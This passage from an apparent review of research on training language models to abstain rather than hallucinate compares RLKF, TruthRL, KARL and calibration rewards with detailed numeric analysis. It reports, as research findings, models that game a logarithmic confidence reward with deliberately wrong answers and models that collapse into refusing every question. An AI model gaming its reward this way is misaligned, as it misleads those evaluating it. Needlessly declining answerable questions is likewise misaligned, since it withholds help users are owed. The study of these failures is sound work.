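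This is good evidence that a model's activity carries information about how well it will answer. Liang and colleagues describe it as self-knowledge, but the evidence for that is weaker, because a probe could do well by detecting that a question concerns an obscure person, and obscure questions are hard for every model. The labels also made the task easier by leaving out questions on which a model's five answers were middling or mixed, where a warning would be most useful.

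To produce training data, Liang and colleagues built an automatic labeller called DreamCatcher. It collects ordinary answers from the model, along with replies to a prompt that asks for uncertainty. As Liang and colleagues define it, the score of an answer combines four parts:

- its similarity in meaning to the model's other answers;
- the probe's estimate of whether the model knows the answer to the question;
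- the share of the reference answer's tokens that it contains;
- its similarity in meaning to the reference answer.

DreamCatcher puts these on a common scale and adds them up. An answer counts as correct if its total is above the median, and as incorrect otherwise. For a known question, the labeller ranks the best factual answer above an expression of uncertainty. For an unknown question, it ranks uncertainty above the lowest-scoring answer, which it treats as a hallucination. When a model's answers to a question are mixed, it ranks the factual answer first, the expression of uncertainty second and the hallucination last.

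The median split is a strange choice because it always puts half of the answers on the correct side, however good or bad the model is. Known questions made up between 45% and 52% of the data for all five models, although their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, ranged from 45.9% to 64.2%. The labels therefore show which questions a model handles better than its own average. If a model can answer 80% of the questions, a median split will mark some of its correct answers as incorrect and teach it to abstain on questions it can answer.

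A human annotator labeled 200 of the answers without seeing DreamCatcher's labels and agreed with them 81% of the time, so the cut-off can't have been wildly wrong for these questions. Agreement was 86% in English and 77% in Chinese. But the annotator disagreed with 23% of the answers that DreamCatcher labeled correct, judging them wrong, so a reward model fitted to these labels will have learned to favour some hallucinations.

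### From the labels to a trained model

The rest of the procedure resembles RLHF. Liang and colleagues fitted a reward model to the rankings, mixed with an equal amount of general-purpose data, and then trained the chat model with PPO. They started the reward model and the policy from the same model so that both would store the same facts. The reward model has no reference answer when it scores a new reply, but it can learn to give expressions of uncertainty a high score when its internal activity resembles its activity on questions it can't answer. The policy shares that activity.

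On held-out rankings, the reward models chose the right reply for 82% to 89% of unknown questions and 66% to 94% of known ones, but only 58% to 78% of mixed ones. This fits the explanation that they rely on a general estimate of whether a question is answerable. That estimate helps less with mixed questions, where the reward model must also identify the correct answer among several.

Training with PPO also had to address the problem Goldberg raised about models that rarely abstain. For some prompts, Liang and colleagues appended the first few tokens of the preferred reply and let the model continue from there. If that reply was an admission of ignorance, the model was trained on completing one. The researchers set the KL penalty to zero, so the reward did not penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour.

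| Model | Average of eight benchmarks, before and after | TruthfulQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-chat-14B | 53.0% → 56.2% | 43.7% → 49.1% |
| Qwen-chat-7B | 46.8% → 48.5% | 49.1% → 50.3% |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 38.2% → 38.8% | 21.5% → 20.9% |
| Llama2-chat-7B | 33.9% → 34.5% | 27.5% → 28.3% |
| Ziya-reader-13B | 41.7% → 42.2% | 34.8% → 37.9% |

All five averages rose, which matters because RLHF often lowers benchmark scores, but three rose by 0.6 points or less. For Qwen-chat-14B, the model with the largest gain, nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from two multiple-choice tests, ARC and WinoGrande. Liang and colleagues included multiple-choice questions in their training data, so practice with the format may explain part of that improvement.

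None of these benchmarks measures abstention, which is the main gap. Liang and colleagues did not report how often their models invented answers to unknown Wikipedia questions before and after training, although the method was meant to reduce this. They also did not train the same models with an ordinary preference reward for comparison. The improvements on TruthfulQA are encouraging for four of the models, but they don't show that knowledge feedback works better than human feedback, or that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge.

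### Finding the boundary by asking repeatedly

Two months later, a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used the same name for a simpler method. In *Rejection Improves Reliability*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ask the model the same question N times and count the correct answers, without looking inside the model. The count determines which pair of replies goes into the reward model's training data.

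With ten samples, the rule works as follows:

| Correct answers out of ten | Preferred reply | Less preferred reply |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A correct answer | An abstention |
| 1 to 9 | A correct answer | A wrong answer |
| 0 | An abstention | A wrong answer |

If the model divides 2,890 by 85 and gets 34 all ten times, the pair trains the reward model to score "34" above an apology. If the model multiplies 3,075 by 8,611 and never gets 26,478,825, the pair ranks an apology above one of the wrong answers. Since the model may not have produced an apology, Xu and colleagues had ChatGPT write 50, most of which recommend a calculator.

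The middle row groups questions that the model gets right once in ten attempts with those it gets right nine times, and the pairs for these questions never include an abstention. The label also depends on luck. If the model has a 10% chance of being right on each attempt, it has a $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, chance of getting all ten wrong. About a third of such questions would therefore count as beyond the boundary, and the rest would teach the reward model only that right answers beat wrong ones. With more samples, fewer questions would count as unknown.

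When a question has no reference answer, Xu and colleagues use self-consistency, on the theory that a model's answers vary less when it knows the answer than when it invents one. They find the largest group of samples that give the same answer. If this group is larger than half of N (rounded up), they mark answering as preferred to abstaining, and if it is smaller, they mark abstaining as preferred. This rule would give the right result for DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays. With three samples the threshold is two, and no date appears twice, so the preferred reply is "I don't know". But a model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in most of its samples, and the rule will then favor the false answer.

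Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, which had already been through RLHF. They trained the reward model first on ordinary preference data and then on their own pairs. They tested it on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. For questions beyond the language model's knowledge boundary, the reward model scored an abstention above a wrong answer only 27.3% of the time before the second step and 64.9% of the time after it. The first figure is direct evidence for the worry about training on user approval, because a reward model trained on what people find helpful mostly scored wrong answers above abstentions.

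### What "reliability" measures

Let $N_c$, $N_r$ and $N_w$ be the numbers of correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers among $N$ questions. Xu and colleagues define

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{N_c}{N}, \qquad \text{truthfulness} = \frac{N_c + N_r}{N}$$

Truthfulness in this sense is the share of replies that are not wrong, so a model that abstains every time gets 100%. Accuracy gives the same model zero. To balance the two, they combine them into a reliability score that depends on the share of questions the model attempts, $a = 1 - N_r/N$:

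$$\text{reliability} = a \cdot \text{truthfulness} + (1-a)\cdot \text{accuracy}$$

Truthfulness counts for more when the model answers more often. If $r = N_r/N$ is the share of questions the model abstains on, the formula simplifies to accuracy plus $r(1-r)$. The bonus for abstaining peaks at 25 percentage points, when the model abstains on half of the questions, and falls to zero when it abstains on all of them.

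The bonus doesn't depend on which questions the model declines. Suppose a model answers every question and gets 25% right, so its reliability is 25%. If we replace a random 37.5% of its replies with "I don't know", accuracy falls to 15.6%, but the bonus adds 23.4 points and reliability rises to about 39%, although the model has learned nothing about the limits of its knowledge. Xu and colleagues also report precision, the share of attempted questions that the model answers correctly. This is a better test because precision rises when the model declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong, but stays the same on average when it declines at random.

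### Fewer errors, and fewer answers

Xu and colleagues tested their method on arithmetic, with a calculator as the checker, and on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions with reference answers. For GSM8K they used only the questions and relied on self-consistency. Each cell of the table gives accuracy, truthfulness and reliability, in percent. A dash means they did not report results for the method on TriviaQA.

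| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 36.1 / 40.6 / 40.4 | 24.6 / 26.2 / 26.2 | 58.9 / 61.2 / 61.1 |
| Prompt that urges caution | 24.1 / 69.0 / 48.8 | 10.4 / 64.3 / 35.2 | 42.4 / 63.7 / 59.2 |
| Ten examples in the prompt | 37.3 / 45.4 / 44.7 | 8.0 / 65.5 / 32.4 | – |
| Rule-based PPO | 27.6 / 67.6 / 51.6 | 8.6 / 59.6 / 33.6 | – |
| RLHF | 27.4 / 59.1 / 49.1 | 17.4 / 42.9 / 36.4 | 51.7 / 63.3 / 62.0 |
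| RLKF | 31.9 / 88.1 / 56.5 | 17.0 / 59.6 / 41.5 | 50.1 / 81.9 / 71.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 / 62.2 / 61.2 | 4.7 / 84.5 / 20.8 | – |
| Consistency check, ten times the cost | 37.9 / 79.9 / 62.3 | 20.1 / 77.1 / 44.6 | – |

On TriviaQA, RLKF raised truthfulness from 61.2% to 81.9%. Wrong answers fell from 38.8% of replies to 18.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 58.9% to 50.1%. (The section on reduced helpfulness and user satisfaction explains when this tradeoff is worthwhile.) Training on the same prompts with the ordinary preference reward (RLHF) also lowered accuracy, to 51.7%, while truthfulness barely changed. RLKF's accuracy was therefore 1.6 points lower than RLHF's, and its truthfulness was 18.6 points higher. Precision rose to 73.5%, compared with 60.2% without a system prompt and 58.5% after RLHF, so the model was not abstaining at random.

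The improvement was larger on arithmetic, where wrong answers fell from 59.4% to 11.9% and precision rose from 37.8% to 72.8%. The cautious prompt made the model abstain at similar rates on easy and hard problems, but after RLKF it declined only about 4% of additions and 90% of multiplications. That is sensible for a model that gets most long multiplications wrong, but it may not require much self-knowledge, because a model can learn which problems to decline from the multiplication sign and the number of digits.

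GSM8K was a harder test, because the method had no reference answers and the signs of difficulty are less obvious. Precision rose only from 25.0% to 29.6%. The random abstainer in the earlier example starts from the same 25% and reaches about 39% reliability. It would beat the RLHF model, both prompts and the rule-based method, and come within about 2.5 points of RLKF. Most of the apparent gain in reliability on this test came from abstaining more often, and a little came from choosing better which questions to answer.

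Rule-based PPO is a useful comparison because it skips the reward model. The language model earns 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues tested it only on arithmetic prompts, where it did better than RLHF but worse than RLKF. One trial with one small model doesn't rule out direct rewards. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers, with the best balance in larger models.

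Supervised fine-tuning beat RLKF on arithmetic, with a reliability of 61.2% against 56.5%. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred replies from their own pairs. Many of these replies were correct answers, and the model won by solving more problems. Its accuracy rose to 52.4%, and it abstained on only about 10% of problems. On GSM8K, which it was not trained on, it abstained on about 80% of problems and answered fewer than 5% correctly. This partly supports Schulman's view that imitation teaches a model how to abstain but not when. However, the comparison with RLKF isn't a fair test of generalisation, because RLKF trained on GSM8K questions.

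The other method that beat RLKF needs no training. It samples five answers, uses ChatGPT to extract the result from each, and abstains if too few agree. This costs about ten times as much per question as a single reply. It also requires an agreement threshold, which Xu and colleagues searched for using 100 validation questions from each data set. RLKF beat every other method that costs the same as a single reply. A company that answers millions of questions a day would have a reason to pay for the training, but someone with a few important questions could ask each one several times and compare the answers.

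Xu and colleagues also compared their model with ChatGPT and GPT-4o, which were current at the time, and concluded that GPT-4o was significantly less reliable on harder tasks, but their own figures don't support this. On multiplication, the hardest category, GPT-4o scored 49.8% for reliability and the RLKF model 47.8%. Over all the arithmetic problems, GPT-4o scored 82.4% and the RLKF model 56.5%. GPT-4o did lack the behaviour that RLKF teaches, since it almost never abstained even though it got half of its multiplications wrong. But the reliability score also counts accuracy, and GPT-4o was much better at arithmetic.

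### A later test on long reasoning

Zhao, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning*, tested a version of Xu and colleagues' method on problems that take many steps, unlike quiz questions and sums, which have short answers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on logic puzzles from BoardgameQA, competition problems from the MATH data set, and Blocksworld, in which the model plans how to rearrange a stack of blocks. They compared RLKF with their own method, Auto-CEI, which rewards the model for admitting that it is unsure only if it has first made a long enough attempt.

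| Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning alone | RLKF with DPO: accuracy / precision / abstention | Auto-CEI: accuracy / precision / abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | 60.2% | 49.3% / 54.2% / 9.0% | 59.7% / 84.5% / 29.4% |
| MATH | 38.7% | 40.0% / 42.2% / 5.1% | 35.6% / 55.6% / 36.1% |
| Blocksworld | 52.0% | 35.2% / 38.1% / 8.2% | 74.8% / 91.5% / 18.3% |

RLKF did badly. The model rarely abstained, and on two of the tasks it was less precise than a fine-tuned model that never abstained. A simpler method, R-Tuning, was also more precise than RLKF, though it abstained far more often. R-Tuning appends an admission of uncertainty to the model's wrong answers and fine-tunes the model on the result.

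Zhao and colleagues argue that training could not reliably separate good from bad replies when the replies were long. The training reward was higher for the right reply in about 70% of pairs for BoardgameQA and MATH, but in only 30% for Blocksworld, which is worse than chance.

The pairing rule probably contributed to the overconfidence. Zhao and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question, and the rule favours abstention only if all 16 are wrong. BoardgameQA has three possible answers: true, false and unknown. A model that guessed at random among them would get all 16 wrong about 0.15% of the time, so the training data would almost never favour abstention. Xu and colleagues had tested their rule on questions with open-ended answers, for which lucky guesses are rare.

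Zhao and colleagues did not fully replicate RLKF, because they used DPO in place of PPO and a separate reward model, and left out the self-consistency pairs. They also ran it as a baseline for their own method, so they had less reason to optimize it. Their results are a reason for caution about using RLKF for long reasoning and multiple-choice questions, but they don't overturn the TriviaQA result, which concerns the kind of factual question RLKF was meant for.

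### How far the frameworks depend on outside facts

Both frameworks base their feedback on what the model knows, measured mostly by checking its answers against an outside source. Two of DreamCatcher's four scores use reference answers that GPT-3.5 wrote from Wikipedia passages. The other two use only the model's own answers and internal activity, though the labels used to train the probe depended partly on consistency with the reference answers. Xu and colleagues use a calculator and TriviaQA's reference answers. Their self-consistency rule is the only part of either framework that can place a question inside or outside the boundary without outside facts, and it had the weakest results.

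The researchers use outside facts only to prepare the training data. During reinforcement learning, the reward model receives a question and a reply but no reference, and the finished model answers from memory. An error in a reference answer can therefore cause a question to be mislabeled as known or unknown, and nothing later will correct it. The labels also describe the model as it was before training. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) also defines known questions as those that the initial model answers correctly. If a company later teaches the model new facts, the old labels will still mark abstaining as the correct response to questions it can now answer.

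*RLKGF* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with a very similar name, reinforcement learning from knowledge graph feedback, which relies on outside facts throughout. A knowledge graph is a database of facts stored as links between things, such as a disease and its symptoms. The reward depends on how well these links connect the contents of the question to those of the reply. Yan and colleagues report more accurate diagnoses on four sets of medical dialogues than with feedback from an AI judge. The reward measures agreement with the graph, so a correct diagnosis scores well whether the model knew it or guessed.

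## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know"

A checker that has the right answer to every question can still train a model to guess. Suppose it gives 1 point for Adam Kalai's correct birthday and 0 for any other reply. "I don't know" always scores 0, while a random date scores 1 about once in 365 tries, so guessing scores higher on average. The problem is the scoring, which determines how sure a model must be before answering is worthwhile.

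### The abstention threshold

Let $c$ be the score for a correct answer, $a$ the score for abstaining and $w$ the score for a wrong answer, and let $q$ be the chance that the model's answer is right. Answering earns $qc + (1-q)w$ on average and abstaining earns $a$, so answering pays when

$$q > \frac{a-w}{c-w}$$

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds |
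|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0%, so always guess |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |

The threshold is $t$ when a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. Adding the same number to all three scores, or doubling them, doesn't change the threshold. Raising the score for abstaining raises it, and the threshold reaches 100% when abstaining scores as much as a correct answer, as with the reward covered in the section on whole-answer verdicts.

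A small penalty for wrong answers deters only wild guesses. With a penalty of 0.01, guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above about 1%. A random guess at a birthday falls below that threshold, but a model that can narrow the date to autumn has a chance of about 1.1%, so it still scores better on average by naming a day than by answering "I don't know".

The rule applies to a model that can estimate its own chance of being right and has learned to maximise its score, but training may not achieve either of these.

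### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues apply this reasoning to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues imagine a Model A that signals its uncertainty correctly and a Model B that is similar but always guesses when unsure. Suppose both know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, and B guesses 4 of the other 40 correctly. B then scores 64 and A scores 60. If each wrong answer lost a point, A would still score 60, but B would score 28.

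Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none, because generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling them from invalid ones. Roughly, a model's rate of false statements is at least twice the rate at which it misclassifies them. Birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This bound applies to models that have only been pretrained. Later training could teach models to abstain, but developers have little reason to teach this while abstaining lowers test scores.

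Kalai and colleagues therefore think that a few extra hallucination tests won't help much, and that the main benchmarks should change their scoring. They also propose that each question state an explicit confidence target, such as 75%, with the penalty for wrong answers set to match. Their prompt to DeepSeek-V3 asked for a date only if the model knew it, but didn't say how sure it had to be.

The incentive to guess follows from the scoring arithmetic. It is harder to establish how much test scores account for hallucinations in real models, because developers train on many signals at once. The closest evidence comes from experiments that train a model on correctness alone.

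### What correctness-only training does to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, used PPO to train four models on competition mathematics, rewarding only correct answers. They then gave the models unanswerable questions and told them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know. Many of the questions were ordinary problems that OpenAI's o3-mini model had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. The training cut the abstention rate by more than 80% in some cases. Afterwards, the models abstained on between 0% and 16% of the questions in each of three test sets.

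Replacing 10% of the training problems with spoiled ones, and rewarding abstention on those, largely reversed the loss. The three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters then abstained on 70% to 99% of the unanswerable questions, though a 1.5-billion-parameter model barely improved on the mathematical ones. The drop in accuracy was minimal on most tests, as Shi and colleagues say, but the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 percentage points on problems from a 2023 American competition. Some of the training labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the problems o3-mini had spoiled and judged about 87% to be properly unanswerable.

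The remedy gives a point for a correct answer to a sound problem, a point for abstaining on a spoiled one, and nothing otherwise. A model therefore scores best by abstaining when the problem is more likely to be spoiled than its answer is to be right. If a problem is sound but too hard for the model, abstaining earns the same zero as a wrong answer, so the reward still favors guessing and doesn't teach the model where its knowledge ends. The factual questions in the test, such as "where are all aliens located?", have no known answer either. A question about Adam Kalai's birthday does have a known answer, and this reward would still encourage a model that doesn't know it to guess.

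### A three-valued reward

For abstention to be worthwhile on ordinary questions, the reward has to score it above a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and two American universities, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Xu and colleagues' rule-based PPO baseline used the same scores, but TruthRL trains with GRPO.

A two-valued reward gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. If a group has two replies to the same question, one an abstention and the other wrong, both score −1, which is also the group mean, so both advantages are zero. A three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention gets an advantage of $(0+0.5)/0.5 = 1$ and the wrong answer gets −1.

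If a correct answer is added to the group, the two-valued reward gives advantages of 1.41 for the correct answer and −0.71 for each of the others. This reward eliminates abstention altogether because abstaining sometimes has a negative advantage and never a positive one. Under the three-valued reward, the advantages are 1.22 for the correct answer, 0 for the abstention and −1.22 for the wrong answer.

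Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, using a language model to compare each answer with a reference answer. They tested the trained models on CRAG and three other question sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table gives average percentages over the four sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Precision, the share of attempted questions that the model got right, can be calculated from the other two figures.

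| Method | From memory: right / wrong / precision | With documents: right / wrong / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 32.1 / 53.1 / 38 | 37.7 / 54.1 / 41 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.8 / 75.2 / 25 | 41.1 / 58.9 / 41 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 / 37 | 40.1 / 48.8 / 45 |
| RLHF | 20.7 / 57.8 / 26 | 42.9 / 49.6 / 46 |
| RLKF (Xu and colleagues' method) | 24.9 / 34.7 / 42 | 37.0 / 35.4 / 51 |
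| Two-valued reward | 36.7 / 63.3 / 37 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 52 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 / 60 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 70 |

From memory, TruthRL cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5% and lost only about one point of accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost more accuracy, with right answers falling from 22.7% to 18.6%, while its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%. The two-valued reward produced the most right answers on both models and almost no abstentions. RLKF did better than RLHF, as in Xu and colleagues' tests, but TruthRL produced more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLKF.

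Wei and colleagues' main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. TruthRL trains on this same quantity, which gives it an advantage over methods with other objectives. But it still scored higher than prompting and the fine-tuned models when Wei and colleagues recalculated the score with half a point added or subtracted for each abstention.

Another of their experiments comes close to testing the threshold rule directly. They trained the model with a score of −0.5, 0 or 0.5 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at 25%, 50% or 75%. As the rule predicts, the model abstained more often as the threshold rose, on 15.4%, 24.0% and then 33.7% of CRAG questions. Its wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8%. The last increase in the threshold removed more right answers (about 6 points) than wrong ones (3.6 points).

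Wei and colleagues also tried labelling in advance which questions the model couldn't answer. They sampled 256 answers to each training question and gave a full point for abstaining if all of them were wrong. This improved results with the two-valued reward but lowered TruthRL's score on CRAG from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to the labels staying fixed while the model changes. Training with DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs scored much lower, at 6.8.

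The quality of the checker also matters. With a simple rule-based checker, the model abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions and answered almost none correctly, probably because such a rule rejects correct answers in unexpected wording. These rejected answers are scored as wrong, so the model's apparent chance of success can fall below the threshold even on questions it can answer correctly.

### When a model stops answering

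The same collapse can happen with a good checker. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the three-valued reward on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. Learning then stopped because the replies in each group no longer differed.

Gao and colleagues attribute this "abstention trap" to the many early groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is about 2.65. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage is the same whether abstaining scores 0 or −0.9, as long as a wrong answer scores less. Such groups push the model towards abstaining before it has had much chance to find correct answers.

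Their remedy, KARL, changes the score for abstaining from group to group. If at least one reply in a group is correct, the question counts as solvable, and abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining scores 1 and a wrong answer still scores −1. KARL therefore estimates the knowledge boundary during training, whereas RLKF fixes it beforehand.

Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this reward and half use a plain correctness reward, which gives both abstentions and errors zero and so doesn't favour abstention. In the second, every question uses this reward. The mixture was necessary because when the first stage used only the correctness reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, the problem Goldberg had warned about.

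| Method, on Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B: right / abstained / wrong | Qwen2.5-7B: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5 |
| RLKF with DPO | 28.7 / 30.7 / 40.6 | 24.9 / 43.2 / 31.9 |
| Correctness reward | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 37.0 / 0.0 / 63.0 |
| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2 |

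Compared with prompting, KARL reduced wrong answers and slightly increased right ones on both models. Whether it beats the fixed reward depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Llama answered 13 more questions per hundred with KARL than with the fixed reward, and about 60% of the extra answers were right. KARL therefore scores higher if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, but not if it loses three times as many. On Qwen, only about 43% of the extra answers were right, so the fixed reward scores higher even when the penalty equals the gain.

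Because Gao and colleagues use Xu and colleagues' reliability score, which gives a bonus for moderate abstention, they conclude that KARL is better throughout. KARL's test of whether a question is solvable is as lenient as Xu and colleagues' pairing rule, since one lucky correct answer in a group is enough to make training discourage abstention.

### Predicting the collapse

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) offers a way to predict such collapses before training. Its main example is a model that must say whether a program is correct. If the model says the program has a bug, it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm the failure. No test can confirm that a program is correct, so the reward gives $b$ points for that verdict without checking it. A working counterexample earns $r$ points and a failed one earns nothing.

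Let $p$ be the share of the model's counterexamples that work, measured before reinforcement learning. On a buggy program, attempting a counterexample earns $pr$ on average, while bluffing always earns $b$. The model should therefore keep making attempts after training when $r/b$ exceeds $1/p$. If half of the attempts succeed, the reward for a working counterexample must be more than twice the reward for a bluff.

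The same formula covers abstention if "I don't know" is treated as the reply with a guaranteed reward. If a correct answer scores 1, abstaining 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, adding $\lambda$ to each gives $1+\lambda$, $\lambda$ and 0. The model should therefore keep answering while $\lambda$ is below $p/(1-p)$. This is the threshold rule again, which Bottman and Oblomkov trace to Chow (1970). Here it applies to the model's average success rate instead of its chance on one question, because a model that hasn't yet learned to tell its good answers from its bad ones will treat them all alike.

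They tested the prediction in seven conditions, using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Four conditions used logic puzzles, in which the task was to determine whether a statement follows from given rules. Two of these four used "sharpened" models, which had first trained with a reward given only for verified answers. The last two columns show $pr/b$, so the predicted threshold is 1 in every row.

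| Condition | $p$ | Highest value below which runs collapsed | Lowest value at which all runs survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, two steps | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic puzzles, three steps | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, sharpened | 0.77 | none collapsed | 1.07 |
| Programs, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Programs, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
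| Abstention on GSM8K | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above the threshold collapsed, which is a good result for a prediction with no fitted constants. But some runs slightly below it also avoided collapse, the gaps for the two program models are wide, and most of the values come from a single run. For abstention, the values correspond to penalties of about 9 and 3, and the predicted limit is 2.3. A penalty of 9 should make a model answer when it is at least 90% sure, but here a model that was right 70% of the time learned to abstain on nearly everything.

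Runs can survive below the threshold because $p$ rises during training. Answering becomes worthwhile again if the model improves at the task before it stops making attempts. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the decline in attempts. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation by comparing the real checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random. The lottery gave the same average reward at the start but no extra reward for improvement. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the real checker survived and two were undecided, while all nine lottery runs collapsed.

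This suggests using mild penalties first and harsher ones once the model has improved. On the three-step puzzles, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest, while models trained at the same payoff ratio from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. When the reward for the checked verdict was too high, at three times the predicted threshold, both program models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

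The prediction also fits the results other researchers got with TruthRL's reward. Before training, Llama was right on about 41% of the Natural Questions it attempted and Qwen on 34%. The limits on the penalty would therefore be about 0.7 and 0.5, but the three-valued reward subtracts 1 for a wrong answer. On CRAG with documents, where Wei and colleagues got good results, Llama was right on 53% of its attempts, which puts the limit just above 1. The comparison is rough, because these are test results and both groups divided by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't do this in their main runs, and they note that it moves the threshold. Still, the apparent trap may partly be a sensible response to the scores, at least until the model learns which questions it can answer.

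### Rewards for stated confidence

Abstention forces a yes-or-no decision, and a person choosing a restaurant can tolerate more doubt than one choosing a dose of medicine. A model could instead give its best answer with a probability and leave the decision to the user. The reward must then make it costly to state the wrong probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with a method called RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If $s$ is the stated confidence and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

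$$R = y - (s-y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, so the average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. If that chance is 30%, a stated confidence of 90% scores 0.99 when the answer is right and −0.81 when it is wrong, an average of −0.27. A stated confidence of 30% scores 0.51 or −0.09, an average of 0.09. A stated confidence of 0% scores 0 either way. When the stated confidence matches the true chance $q$, the average reward is $q^2$, so the model can also increase its reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

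Other proper scoring rules can fail at this last point. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model can escape its penalties by giving a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence. If the reward is one point for correctness plus the logarithmic score, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success scores about −0.31 on average, while a deliberate error with zero confidence scores 0. Damani and colleagues saw this happen on a toy prediction task. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer nearly every time, so its confidence was perfectly calibrated but its accuracy was zero, compared with 34.4% for the model trained with the Brier score.

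Confidence rewards are closely related to abstention thresholds. A model that states 70% confidence in effect answers at any threshold below 70% and abstains at any above it. If we score those decisions at every threshold $t$ from 0 to 1, giving $1-t$ for a correct answer and $-t$ for a wrong one, the average is exactly half of the RLCR reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends this to weighted averages, so a designer could give more weight to the high thresholds that matter in medicine.

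### Putting the threshold in the prompt

With explicit confidence targets, the user states a confidence threshold and the model decides whether to answer. Some models already do this, though imperfectly. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, given no threshold, was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 67.5%. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model responded to it but gave its own confidence about one and a half times as much weight as the threshold.

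Training a model to follow the target more closely was difficult. Wu and colleagues (2025) put random targets in the prompts and used the matching penalties with GRPO, but the model hallucinated about as often whatever the target was. They attributed this to noise from training on so many targets at once. Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) argued that a single model lacks the capacity to handle every attitude to risk, so they trained separate models for different penalties. These are serious objections to Kalai and colleagues' proposal, since stating a target is of little use if models can't learn to follow it.

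He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, counter that the training method was at fault. Most groups of replies contain only one or two different rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation then removes the effect of the penalty's size. In the group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is 2.65 whether the target is 50% or 90%. Without the division, it is 0.875 at 50% and 7.875 at 90%, so the model can learn the difference.

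Without the division, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the target approaches 100%, so the strictest targets dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three scores by $(1-t)^k$, which doesn't change the threshold, and raise $k$ gradually from 0 to 1. At a target of 90%, this moves the score for a right answer from 1 to 0.1 and the score for a wrong answer from −9 to −0.9. The abstention rate fluctuated sharply when $k$ was fixed at 0, and the model failed to distinguish the targets when $k$ was fixed at 1.

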